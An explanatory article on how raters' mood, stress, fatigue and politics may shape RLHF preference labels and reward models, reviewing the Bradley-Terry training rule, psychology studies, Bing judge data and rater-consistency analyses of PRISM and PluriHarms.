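# How raters' mood, stress and politics affect preference data and reward models

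## How do raters' judgements become a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to make it useful, partly by showing people, called raters, two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. Each recorded choice is a preference label.

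Raters also have moods, get tired and hold political loyalties, and any of these might affect which answer they pick. Researchers have documented political differences between raters and traced them into trained models, but the evidence on mood and stress comes mainly from other kinds of labelling, from psychology and from theory. Where these influences could enter a reward model depends on what happens to a label after the rater picks an answer.

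Developers use comparisons because many qualities have no correct answer to check against. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that no program can settle which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder in the way it can check a sum. People also find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

### From one label to a trained model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard process in three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the language model on example prompts with good responses. The developer then uses preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

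Suppose a user asks what a tariff is, and the language model writes two answers. Answer A is short and plain, while B is longer and discusses who bears the cost. A rater marks A as slightly better. The interface may well record that the preference was slight (Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie), but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

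The reward model reads a prompt with one answer and returns a single number. To learn from the label it needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. If 75% of raters prefer A, the difference r_A − r_B has to be ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A 90% preference needs a difference of about 2.2. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

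Suppose the reward model, early in its training, gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0.5. The formula puts the chance of a rater preferring A at 40%. The rater did prefer A, so training measures the error as −ln(0.40), about 0.9, and adjusts the reward model to raise A's score relative to B's. One label changes the scores very little, but over many thousands of labels the reward model learns which features of an answer raters tend to prefer. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.

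In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If A outscores B by 1.1 and λ is 1, the odds of the model writing A rather than B triple. If λ is 0.5, they increase ninefold. The model can therefore come to favour an answer much more strongly than a three-to-one majority of raters did, even if part of that majority came from the raters' mood.

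Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the ideal case so that an answer's score equals λ times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the shared term cancels. DPO substitutes what remains for r_A − r_B and trains the model to widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer. The result still depends on raters' judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite earlier work in which training too hard against imperfect preferences caused similar problems with and without an explicit reward model.

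Both routes assume that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out these assumptions in *Position*, a paper arguing that feedback data may not reflect genuine preferences. They accept them as a fair approximation when one answer is clearly better, but doubt them for value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive. Lambert is blunter about the theory behind a single score. It requires preferences to be stable and well ordered, but real preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular, with a rater preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

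### Who the raters are

Paid workers whom developers reach through outside firms do much of the labelling. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it partners with data work platforms whose workers do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), drawing on a risk report by the company, reports around 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. The 133 million figure counts exchanges with a model, not preference labels, since most of the workers could hold open-ended conversations as well as rate answers.

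Ordinary users also supply feedback, often without thinking of themselves as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in discussing how such systems persuade, presumes that these choices are used to train a reward model. Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which record a verdict on a single answer. Because these verdicts don't compare two answers, they are not preference labels in the strict sense, and developers need a different training method to learn from them directly. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback, bug reports and data that users have permitted for training among the possible inputs to recent Claude models.

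Some labels come from programs or language models instead of people. In narrow domains, a program can build the pair by preferring a correct solution to an incorrect one, or an answer that followed an instruction to write in lower case to one that didn't. Elsewhere, another language model judges the answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe such AI judges as increasingly replacing human evaluators. An AI judge doesn't have a human rater's passing moods or stress, but human labels are one source of its criteria for a good answer.

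Outsiders can learn very little about any of these people. The passage on crowd workers in Anthropic's system card covers fair pay and workplace standards, but gives no head count, demographic breakdown or political make-up. Anthropic is not alone in this. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found persistent opacity about data labour across most or all of them. In the next edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100 (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025), and Stanford HAI's article of the same title names training data as a subject on which the entire industry is opaque. Commercial terms are part of the reason. Lambert notes that contracts with data vendors often restrict the release of the data, and that raters' instructions normally never leave the lab.

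Academic papers disclose more, but usually not their annotators' politics. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract what papers from the main computational linguistics venues disclosed about 2,667 labelling tasks between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported on recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks, but on annotator training for only 18.7%. In a separate set of 72 tasks that the team checked by hand, the papers never reported the annotators' political orientation. Anyone who wants to know whether annotators' politics affected a published dataset will usually have to collect new labels.

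### Traits and states

Raters' judgements may differ because of traits, which are lasting characteristics such as party loyalty and ideology, or states, which are passing conditions such as mood, stress and fatigue. An exhausted rater, for example, may disagree with her own verdict from last month. Most research on bias in labelling has dealt with traits. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus on states, and make the score in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state as well as on the prompt and answer. In their account, a reward model learns from an average over the states raters were in while they worked. They propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but offer no direct evidence that stress has changed preference labels.

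Partisanship, or attachment to a political party, is mostly a trait and mood is a state, but anger after an election has elements of both. Which result angers a rater depends on their party, and the timing of the election determines when the anger starts and how long it lasts. A developer who collected labels in the two weeks after an election could have equal numbers of raters from each party and still find that one party's raters were much angrier than the other's.

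A single questionnaire can record a rater's party, but a temporary state such as mood or stress shows up in the data only if someone logs the conditions of work. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets open to researchers often include timestamps and sometimes rater identities, but usually not time on task, breaks or what the rater had been reading beforehand.

### Noise, shift and agreement

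Whether raters' mood, stress or politics harms a reward model depends on the kind of error it causes. Random errors, such as when a rater misclicks or is cheerful on one pair and irritable on the next, roughly cancel over many labels. A systematic error pushes labels in one direction, so it doesn't cancel. If tired raters lean toward the shorter answer, for example, every batch of labels from tired raters contains that lean.

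Collecting more labels reduces random error but not systematic bias. With 100 independent labels on an evenly matched pair, chance alone moves the observed preference by about 5 percentage points either way. With 10,000 labels, it moves it by about half a point. A bias that turns a true 50% into 53% is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 labels. With 10,000, the bias is just as large, but the 53% looks like a precise measurement of the true preference.

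Even noise averages away slowly when raters work under shared conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the raters in each group share a vendor and working conditions. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is a guess to show the scale, since nobody has measured that correlation among preference raters.

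Developers check their labels mostly by measuring between-rater agreement, or how often different raters give the same item the same label. *Ethics and Persuasion* quotes rates of 76% for annotators whom OpenAI had screened for agreement and 63% for Anthropic's. Raters flipping coins would agree half the time, and 63% is roughly what a clear majority produces. If 75% of raters prefer A, two raters picked at random agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The two companies also wanted different things from their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's practice with Anthropic's 2022 study, in which Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

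A shared bias can raise agreement between raters, so high agreement does not show that labels are unbiased. If raters in an ordinary state would split evenly between two answers, any two of them would agree about 50% of the time. If the same strain on all of them led 80% to pick the more soothing answer, agreement would rise to 68%, and a quality check would record an improvement. Traits create a related risk when raters are screened for agreement. If most of the pool leans one way politically, the screen may remove people who lean the other way.

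The other check is within-rater consistency, which is how often a rater gives the same item the same label on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale on three occasions, though these were ratings of single answers, not preference labels. High consistency doesn't show that a rater is applying the standard the developer intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every retest, even if the developer had emotional support in mind, and so will a partisan who reliably prefers answers that flatter one party. A repeat can reveal the effect of mood or stress only if the rater's state has changed in between, because a rater who sees the same pair twice in one bad afternoon may give the same answer both times.

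## Do mood and stress change the labels people give?

Mood can change people's judgements of unrelated things, but the effect is smaller and less reliable than early experiments suggested. No published experiment appears to have altered raters' mood or stress and then had them compare two answers from a language model. The evidence on preference labels is therefore indirect. It comes from psychology and from studies of other tasks done by crowd workers, who are paid to do small online jobs.

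### Mood as evidence

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed the best-known explanation, the feelings-as-information account, in 1983. People often judge a thing by how they feel about it, but they notice a feeling more readily than its source. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, gives the example of Tom, who feels good when he sees Susan and assumes she is the cause, though it may be the weather. Moods are easy to misread in this way because, unlike anger, they aren't about anything in particular. A rater could likewise mistake her bad mood for a reaction to the answer she is judging.

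If people treat mood as evidence, they should stop relying on it once they have another explanation for the mood. Schwarz and Clore tested this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They asked 61 undergraduates to describe a happy or sad event in vivid detail, which put them in a matching mood, and then to rate how satisfied they were with their lives as a whole. The students sat in a small, odd room. The experimenters told some students that the room might make them tense, others that it might make them elated, and the rest nothing.

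Sad students who had heard nothing about the room rated their lives at 5.7 out of 11, compared with 8.9 for a control group whose mood the experimenters had left alone. Sad students who expected the room to make them tense gave 8.6, almost the same as the controls. They could blame the room for their mood, so they did not take it as a sign that their lives were going badly. Sad students who expected the room to cheer them up gave 4.4, although the drop from 5.7 was not statistically significant. Happy students who had heard nothing about the room gave 8.6, no higher than the controls, so only the sad mood made a difference. Each of these averages comes from about nine people.

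In a second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being less satisfied with their lives when it rained, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

### How large and how reliable is the effect?

The finding that weather affects reported life satisfaction has not held up. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American sample of a million people, and weather made almost no difference to life satisfaction in either. The original effect was also implausibly large. It was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the difference of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse.

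Schwarz replied that the large surveys did not measure mood, and that the 1983 experiment was about mistaking the source of a mood, not about the weather. Simonsohn agrees that the theory may still be right. Weather seems to have only a tiny effect on mood, so rain might not change life satisfaction even if mood does.

Laboratory experiments that change people's feelings directly are a better test. *When Does Affect Influence Consumer Judgement?* combines 212 effects from 90 experiments and finds that people judge products more favourably when they feel good. The average effect is midway between small and medium, or about a third of a standard deviation by the usual convention. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, that would be about 7 points. However, the average includes the effects of feelings that the product itself caused. Only feelings unrelated to what is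 being rated would count as a bias in a rater, and their effect may well be smaller.

*Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?* combines 50 studies in which researchers disgusted people, for example with a foul taste or smell, before or while they made moral judgements. On average, disgust made the judgements 0.11 standard deviations harsher, but the effect fell to about zero (−0.01) after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. This is mildly reassuring about raters who have just read something revolting, although a brief laboratory exposure is very different from months of reading such material.

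People's everyday moods also correlate with their judgements. *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect* reports three studies, the largest with 1,065 people, in which participants judged events more likely when they matched their mood. Happy people, for instance, thought good weather was more likely. The studies did not assign these moods, so a generally cheerful temperament could explain both the mood and the judgement.

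A good mood does not always lead to a more generous rating. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which people who had sat in an unpleasant room rated their well-being lower than people who had sat in a pleasant one, but rated their own housing higher, perhaps because it looked good by comparison. Schwarz notes that someone who still feels happy while reading a sad story may conclude that it is not a good sad story. A cheerful rater might mark down a message of condolence for the same reason. Even a developer who knew that a batch of raters had been in a bad mood would find it hard to predict which answers they had favoured.

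Mood may also affect how carefully people think. When Schwarz and his colleagues gave happy and sad people strong or weak arguments, the sad people thought the arguments through and the happy people did not. Other researchers have often replicated this result. A rater in a good mood might therefore be more likely to miss a flaw in a fluent answer.

### Choosing between two options

Most of these experiments asked people to judge one thing at a time, whereas a preference label records a comparison. Mood can change a preference label only if it affects the rater's opinion of one answer more than the other. If a good mood raised the rater's opinion of both answers equally, the label would stay the same, though a rating of either answer alone could go up.

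Qiu and Yeung (2008), in *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, found that the order of the options can produce this imbalance. Students in Singapore spent about 20 minutes writing about a happy or unhappy experience, then chose between mango desserts from photographs shown one after another. When 55 students chose between two desserts, 69.0% of the happy students chose the first, compared with 38.5% of the unhappy students. When 131 students chose among three desserts, the figures were 49.2% and 25.8%.

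Their explanation is that people attach their mood to the first option they evaluate, and then discount it when they evaluate the others. When the desserts also differed in flavour, students seemed to wait until they had seen all three before judging, and the pattern reversed. 48% of the happy students chose the last dessert, compared with 26% of the unhappy ones. Two further experiments, which controlled when people made their judgements, mostly supported this explanation.

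The estimated effect was large. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference between happy and unhappy students in the two-dessert experiment was equivalent to a score gap of about 1.3 points, slightly more than the gap that produces a three-to-one majority. The estimate is rough because there were so few students, and the data are compatible with anything from almost zero to about 2.4 points.

Developers can remove most of the harm from this kind of bias by shuffling the answers. Suppose 75% of raters would normally prefer answer A, but a good mood makes them lean toward the first answer as strongly as the happy students did. A would win about 87% of the time when it came first and 57% when it came second, or 72% overall. The labels would slightly understate A's lead, but the mood would not favour any particular kind of answer.

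Shuffling the order of answers doesn't help if mood changes which qualities raters value. A stressed rater who wants reassurance would pick the gentler answer wherever it appeared. Qiu and Yeung looked for effects of order, using desserts that other people had liked about equally, so their experiments can't show whether mood also changes what people like.

### Crowd workers in good and bad moods

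The most direct study of mood in online labelling is *Just the Right Mood for HIT!* by Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020). It involved 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker first chose which of nine pictured moods matched their own. About 74% reported a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. Each worker then did one of four tasks, such as looking up a shop's rating or judging whether a review was positive, through either an ordinary web form or one of two chat interfaces. Earlier research cited in the paper had linked workers' moods to their engagement.

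Qiu and colleagues report that workers in a pleasant mood produced work of over 20% higher quality, but their conclusion describes this as the best case. Accuracy differed significantly between moods only when workers looked up shop ratings through a chat interface. Workers in pleasant moods got 68% right with one style of chat and 63% with the other, compared with 46% and 43% for workers in unpleasant moods. Each combination of task and interface had 50 workers, perhaps a dozen of them in an unpleasant mood, and with so many combinations to compare, two p-values just above 0.03 are weak evidence. Workers in unpleasant moods got 76% right on the same task when they used the web form, so they may just have disliked chatting, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.

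Even a stronger correlation would not show that bad moods cause errors, because the workers reported their own moods. Someone who slept badly or is worried about the rent may be both gloomier and less accurate. Researchers have to assign moods at random to separate the effect of mood from the effects of factors like poor sleep and worry.

Priming people to feel a mood and asking them how they feel can give opposite results. In the three experiments of *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* (2013), workers primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, while workers who merely reported feeling happy did worse. A researcher with only the self-reports might have concluded that happiness harms creative work.

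*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) used simulated annotators and found that assigning items to them according to their mood, fatigue and past accuracy reduced labelling errors. Because the simulation assumed that mood and fatigue affect performance, it can't show whether they do in real annotators.

### Accuracy and direction

The crowd-worker study measured accuracy, but the direction of the errors matters at least as much for a reward model. Suppose a worker labels 100 posts, half of them hateful, and gets 80 right. If she wrongly flags ten harmless posts and misses ten hateful ones, she labels 50 posts as hateful, which is the correct total. If all 20 errors are missed hateful posts, she labels only 30 as hateful, and a model trained on her labels will learn to be too lenient. Many preference questions have no correct answer, so studies of them can measure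 only which way mood or stress shifts the labels.

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues interviewed nine workers who had labelled tweets about women as hate speech or not. One said that on some days they might think "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and mark a tweet as not hateful. The simplest version of mood as information would predict the opposite, that an irritable person finds more tweets offensive. The worker was guessing about their own behaviour, and the interviewers did not compare labels from good and bad days.

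Earlier items can also affect later labels. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that when annotators had given extreme emotion scores to earlier recorded sentences, they tended to rate the next sentence closer to that extreme. A sentence could seem angrier after a furious one than after a calm one. The annotators' mood may not have changed, since people also judge each item by comparing it with the last.

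Models trained on the most biased sentences performed best and made the most confident predictions, so good performance is not evidence that labels are free of this bias. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) also finds that the amount of surrounding conversation annotators see changes their emotion labels and the performance of models trained on those labels. Raters who compare answers also work through long queues, so an especially bad pair might change how they judge the next one, but these studies examined emotion labels, not preferences.

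### Strain among annotators

Stress at work may last much longer than a mood a researcher induces with a sad memory. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, most public evidence of psychological strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, in which people read or view harmful material to classify it. One worker Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed could usually keep going on other tasks, but had to leave the computer every 30 minutes or so when labelling hate speech. The worker said it was exhausting even with emotional distance.

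Much less is known about people who rank answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest two ways these workers could come under strain. Workers may rotate between safety labelling and preference ranking for the same vendor, and carry strain from one task to the other. The prompts or answers they rank may also be distressing. Outsiders can't tell how common either is.

Strain would not necessarily change the labels, because a distressed worker may still apply the rules correctly. The nine workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed had a strong reason to do so, since they all worked mainly for money and a client who disliked their labels could refuse to pay. Some said they followed the client's definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it.

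Detailed instructions may limit the influence of mood and stress, at least where a client can check the labels. But raters who compare answers often have more discretion, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022.

### What an experiment would have to measure

Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether mood changes preference labels by randomly assigning raters to a happy, sad or neutral mood and having them all compare the same pairs of answers. *Manipulating emotions for ground truth emotion analysis* (2020) describes a way to induce these moods online. Its 517 participants watched a film clip meant to make them happy, sad or neither, then rated their feelings on a nine-point scale. Qiu and colleagues consider it unethical to put workers in a bad mood for research. The film study reduced the harm by offering everyone the happy clip at the end.

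Researchers could test whether mood makes raters less accurate by using pairs with one clearly correct answer. To test whether mood changes which kind of answer raters prefer, they would need pairs of similar quality that differ in one respect, such as a warm answer and a blunt one, or a long answer and a short one. They would also have to shuffle the order of the answers and record which one each rater read first, to distinguish a preference for the first answer from a preference for warmth.

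Asking raters about their mood just before the labelling could remove the film's effect on their labels, as a question about the weather removed the effect of rain in the 1983 telephone experiment. Researchers could ask afterwards instead, or check the film's effect on mood in a separate group.

Stress is harder to study, because a short film can't reproduce weeks of disturbing work and nobody should impose such work for an experiment. A vendor whose workers already do both safety labelling and preference ranking could instead randomise the order of their tasks, without showing anyone more harmful material than usual. Half the workers would label harmful material before ranking answers. The others would spend the same time on harmless material first and do their safety labelling after the ranking. Both groups would be equally tired when they started ranking, so a difference in their preferences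 would suggest that the harmful material caused it.

Either experiment would need about 4,400 independent labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose the warmer answer. With 175 raters per group, roughly the number in the film study, each rater would have to judge about 25 pairs. The experiment would need more than this because labels from the same rater are not fully independent.

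## How consistent is one rater from one occasion to the next?

Raters often label the same item differently when they see it again. Their labels also drift with the time of day and how long they have been working. Mood or stress could cause some of this inconsistency. Most of the evidence comes from scores and category labels. People chose between two answers from a language model in only one of the studies below.

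### The hour and the day

Microsoft pays people to judge the results of its search engine, Bing, and has enough of their labels to detect very small shifts. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand of these labels. Each label was a judge's grade for one web page on one search query. There were five grades, from "bad" to "perfect", which the team converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

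Judges' scores for pages varied with the time of day, which should not affect what a page deserves. At 2 p.m. local time, scores averaged almost 2 points above the overall mean, while judges working between 2 and 6 a.m. gave much lower scores. Hourly averages ranged from 3.8 points below the mean to 2.7 above it. Averages for the days of the week differed by a little over 2 points. Scores were generally higher early in the week, although American judges gave their highest scores at weekends and Spanish judges gave low scores on Mondays.

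Two points is a small difference for a single page. The grades are 25 points apart, so moving about one label in twelve up a grade would raise the average by 2 points. But the versions of the search engine that Bing compares usually differ by a few points at most. If judges rated the old version's results before dawn and the new version's at lunchtime, the new version could score higher because of timing alone.

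Thomas and colleagues found that the hour and the weekday still had clear effects in a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate baseline for each judge. Stricter judges working at night therefore do not fully explain the pattern. The model did not compare the same judge scoring the same page twice, so differences between the pages available at night and during the day could still explain part of it. Differences between judges also mattered more than the time of judging. Even after the model allowed for the hour, the baselines of the middle half of judges spanned 15 points.

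These judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and specialists audited their work. Bing paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more incentive to hurry.

In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures dropped by close to 1.5 points almost overnight. The measure draws on tens of thousands of labels a day and normally moves by about 0.1 points. Neither the judging system nor the workload had changed. Most of the drop came from judges in a few countries, and the biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people observe a major religious festival that had just begun. When the team collected new labels, the score returned to normal, so the search results had not become worse.

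Thomas and colleagues suspect that some judges were tired or hungry, but could not interview them to find out. Or some regular judges may have taken time off while stricter ones did more of the work. The shift remained even when averaged over tens of thousands of labels a day.

Mood and fatigue are among the explanations they consider for the daily pattern, but nobody asked the judges how they felt. Other researchers had found that people smile less when they are awake overnight, and that the cheerfulness of Twitter posts follows a similar daily curve, although the posts are more cheerful in the evening than the Bing scores would suggest.

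If every score rose by the same amount at 2 p.m., preference labels would not change, just as they would not if a good mood raised the scores of both answers equally. The rise could still mislead a developer who compared ratings of single answers given at different times.

### Fatigue

The Bing scores also rose by about 1.1 points for each hour a judge worked without a long break. As the session went on, judges spent less time on each label and their scores varied less. Thomas and colleagues think a tired judge may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check it, though they note the good grades may also have been easier to click. Tiredness alone can't explain the drift, because at night the drift reversed and judges became harsher the longer they worked.

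A tired rater who has to choose between two answers might stop looking for the flaw that separates them and fall back on a habit, such as choosing the one on the left. Bing's judges tended to favor the left. In one test, 1,000 untrained judges compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a neon green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced judges comparing about 5,000 pairs, the page on the left gained only about 2%. Thomas and colleagues suggest that such effects might grow as judges tire, but they did not test this.

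Fatigue might also lead raters to repeat the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Early on, the students gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average. By the last batches, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear increase for two of the three students. The team describes this as consistent with labelling on autopilot.

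The runs of the same label are too short to show much inattention. If the tweets came in random order, even fully attentive raters would average runs of about 1.6 tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels. A rater who called 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.9. The longer runs may therefore mean only that two students came to favour one label, possibly because of fatigue, a changed standard or a different mix of tweets.

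Agreement between the students also fell, from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median time from one label to the next fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but speed did not predict agreement on individual tweets. Agreement was higher on tweets that the students labelled close together in time. It was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart.

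Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases similarly. They also note that the later batches coincided with deadlines and exam preparation, which may be why the students spread out their work. But the gaps between students' labels were longest in these later batches, when the students had already been labelling for weeks, so it is hard to separate the effects of the gap and fatigue. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also be explained if students sometimes sat together and talked, although the procedure called for independent work. These figures compare different raters, and no student labelled the same tweet twice for the analysis.

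### The same item two weeks later

A more direct test is to give people the same items again after they have had time to forget their answers. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, did this for hate speech in English and German. People agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less often than researchers implicitly assume when they collect each label only once. The team did not find that labels were less consistent when the language changed, although they had expected this because people tend to find offensive phrases weaker in a second language.

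*Consistency is Key* (2023), by some of the same researchers, reports similar levels of consistency on four other labelling tasks. Sixteen American crowd workers labelled 50 items for each task, then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74% of the time on average. They were least consistent when judging whether a text was positive, negative or objective (69%), and most consistent on a grammatical task, deciding whether an expression refers to anything (81%). Their consistency in labelling offensive language was 74%.

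Workers contradicted their own earlier labels on about 26% of items and another worker's labels on about 33%. Workers with fixed opinions would never have contradicted themselves, so much of what looks like disagreement between people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

The researchers picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the items were harder than usual. The sample was also small, and 14 of the 30 people who started did not finish. For comparison, Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study of search judges who unknowingly saw near-identical copies of documents they had already labelled. The judges gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time.

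*Consistency is Key* describes two earlier studies in which raters became less consistent as the gap between ratings grew, from minutes to days in one study and from a week to a month in the other. When raters judge the same item twice in one session, their consistency may partly reflect memory. A search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers found only 56 that reported within-rater consistency, more than half of them on machine translation.

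### Near-identical items in feedback on AI

In most preference datasets, raters don't see the same answers twice, so nobody can calculate how consistent each rater was. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which the same person had scored very similar items. They counted scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

For the first dataset, PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Of 683 similar pairs, 136 (20%) were inconsistent. The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is, and 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

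Only some of the 136 PRISM cases are changes of mind about the same answer. The two answers were identical in 65 of them and came from the same model in 44. Even identical answers could look better or worse depending on what was beside them, since raters saw up to four answers at once at the start of a conversation and two at each later turn. Some repeats may have appeared together on one screen, because both answers at each later turn came from the same model. The slider showed no numbers, which made it hard for raters to reproduce an earlier score. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scale adds some noise within each person's ratings.

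Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, matched on the prompt alone. If so, it mostly reflects raters giving different scores to different answers, which is not inconsistent.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from about 100 people who rated the same seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that only three of those pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistencies", a rater scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as a careful rater might.

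The three equivalent pairs give a fairer estimate: a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

These pairs also show the difference between random and systematic error. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the average harm rating was 48 for one wording and 49 for the other. For the reactor prompts, 24% of raters changed their score by that much, but the rewording moved raters mostly in one direction, and the average fell from 80 to 65.

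### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four categories.

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion but has to enter something. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart.
- A constructed preference is an opinion that the rater forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It carries some information about the rater's values, but may change when other considerations come to mind.
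- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread answer or a misunderstood scale.
- A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though the rater may not have fully settled it.

They applied these categories to the 44 exact repeats in PRISM with inconsistent scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including one where a rater gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and that answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as a score of 47 for an answer that merely repeated the question and that the same rater also scored 1. They classed only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

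The researchers inferred these categories mainly from the content, without asking the raters what they were thinking. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could imagine no reason to prefer one score over another. But a rater might find a greeting friendly one day and uselessly generic the next, which would be a constructed preference. The percentages don't show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings.

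If mood affects ratings, it is likely to affect constructed preferences. The same rater might notice that the answer about Kanye West is evasive when in a bad mood and that it is fair when in a better one, and so score it differently. Careless reading could produce the same difference in scores without any change of mood.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict (harmful or not harmful) on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency makes the combined ratings too permissive.

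For this analysis, the researchers measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, rather than by repeating items. They divided how much each rater's scores varied within a theme by how much the same rater's scores varied across random sets of prompts. A low ratio counted as consistent.

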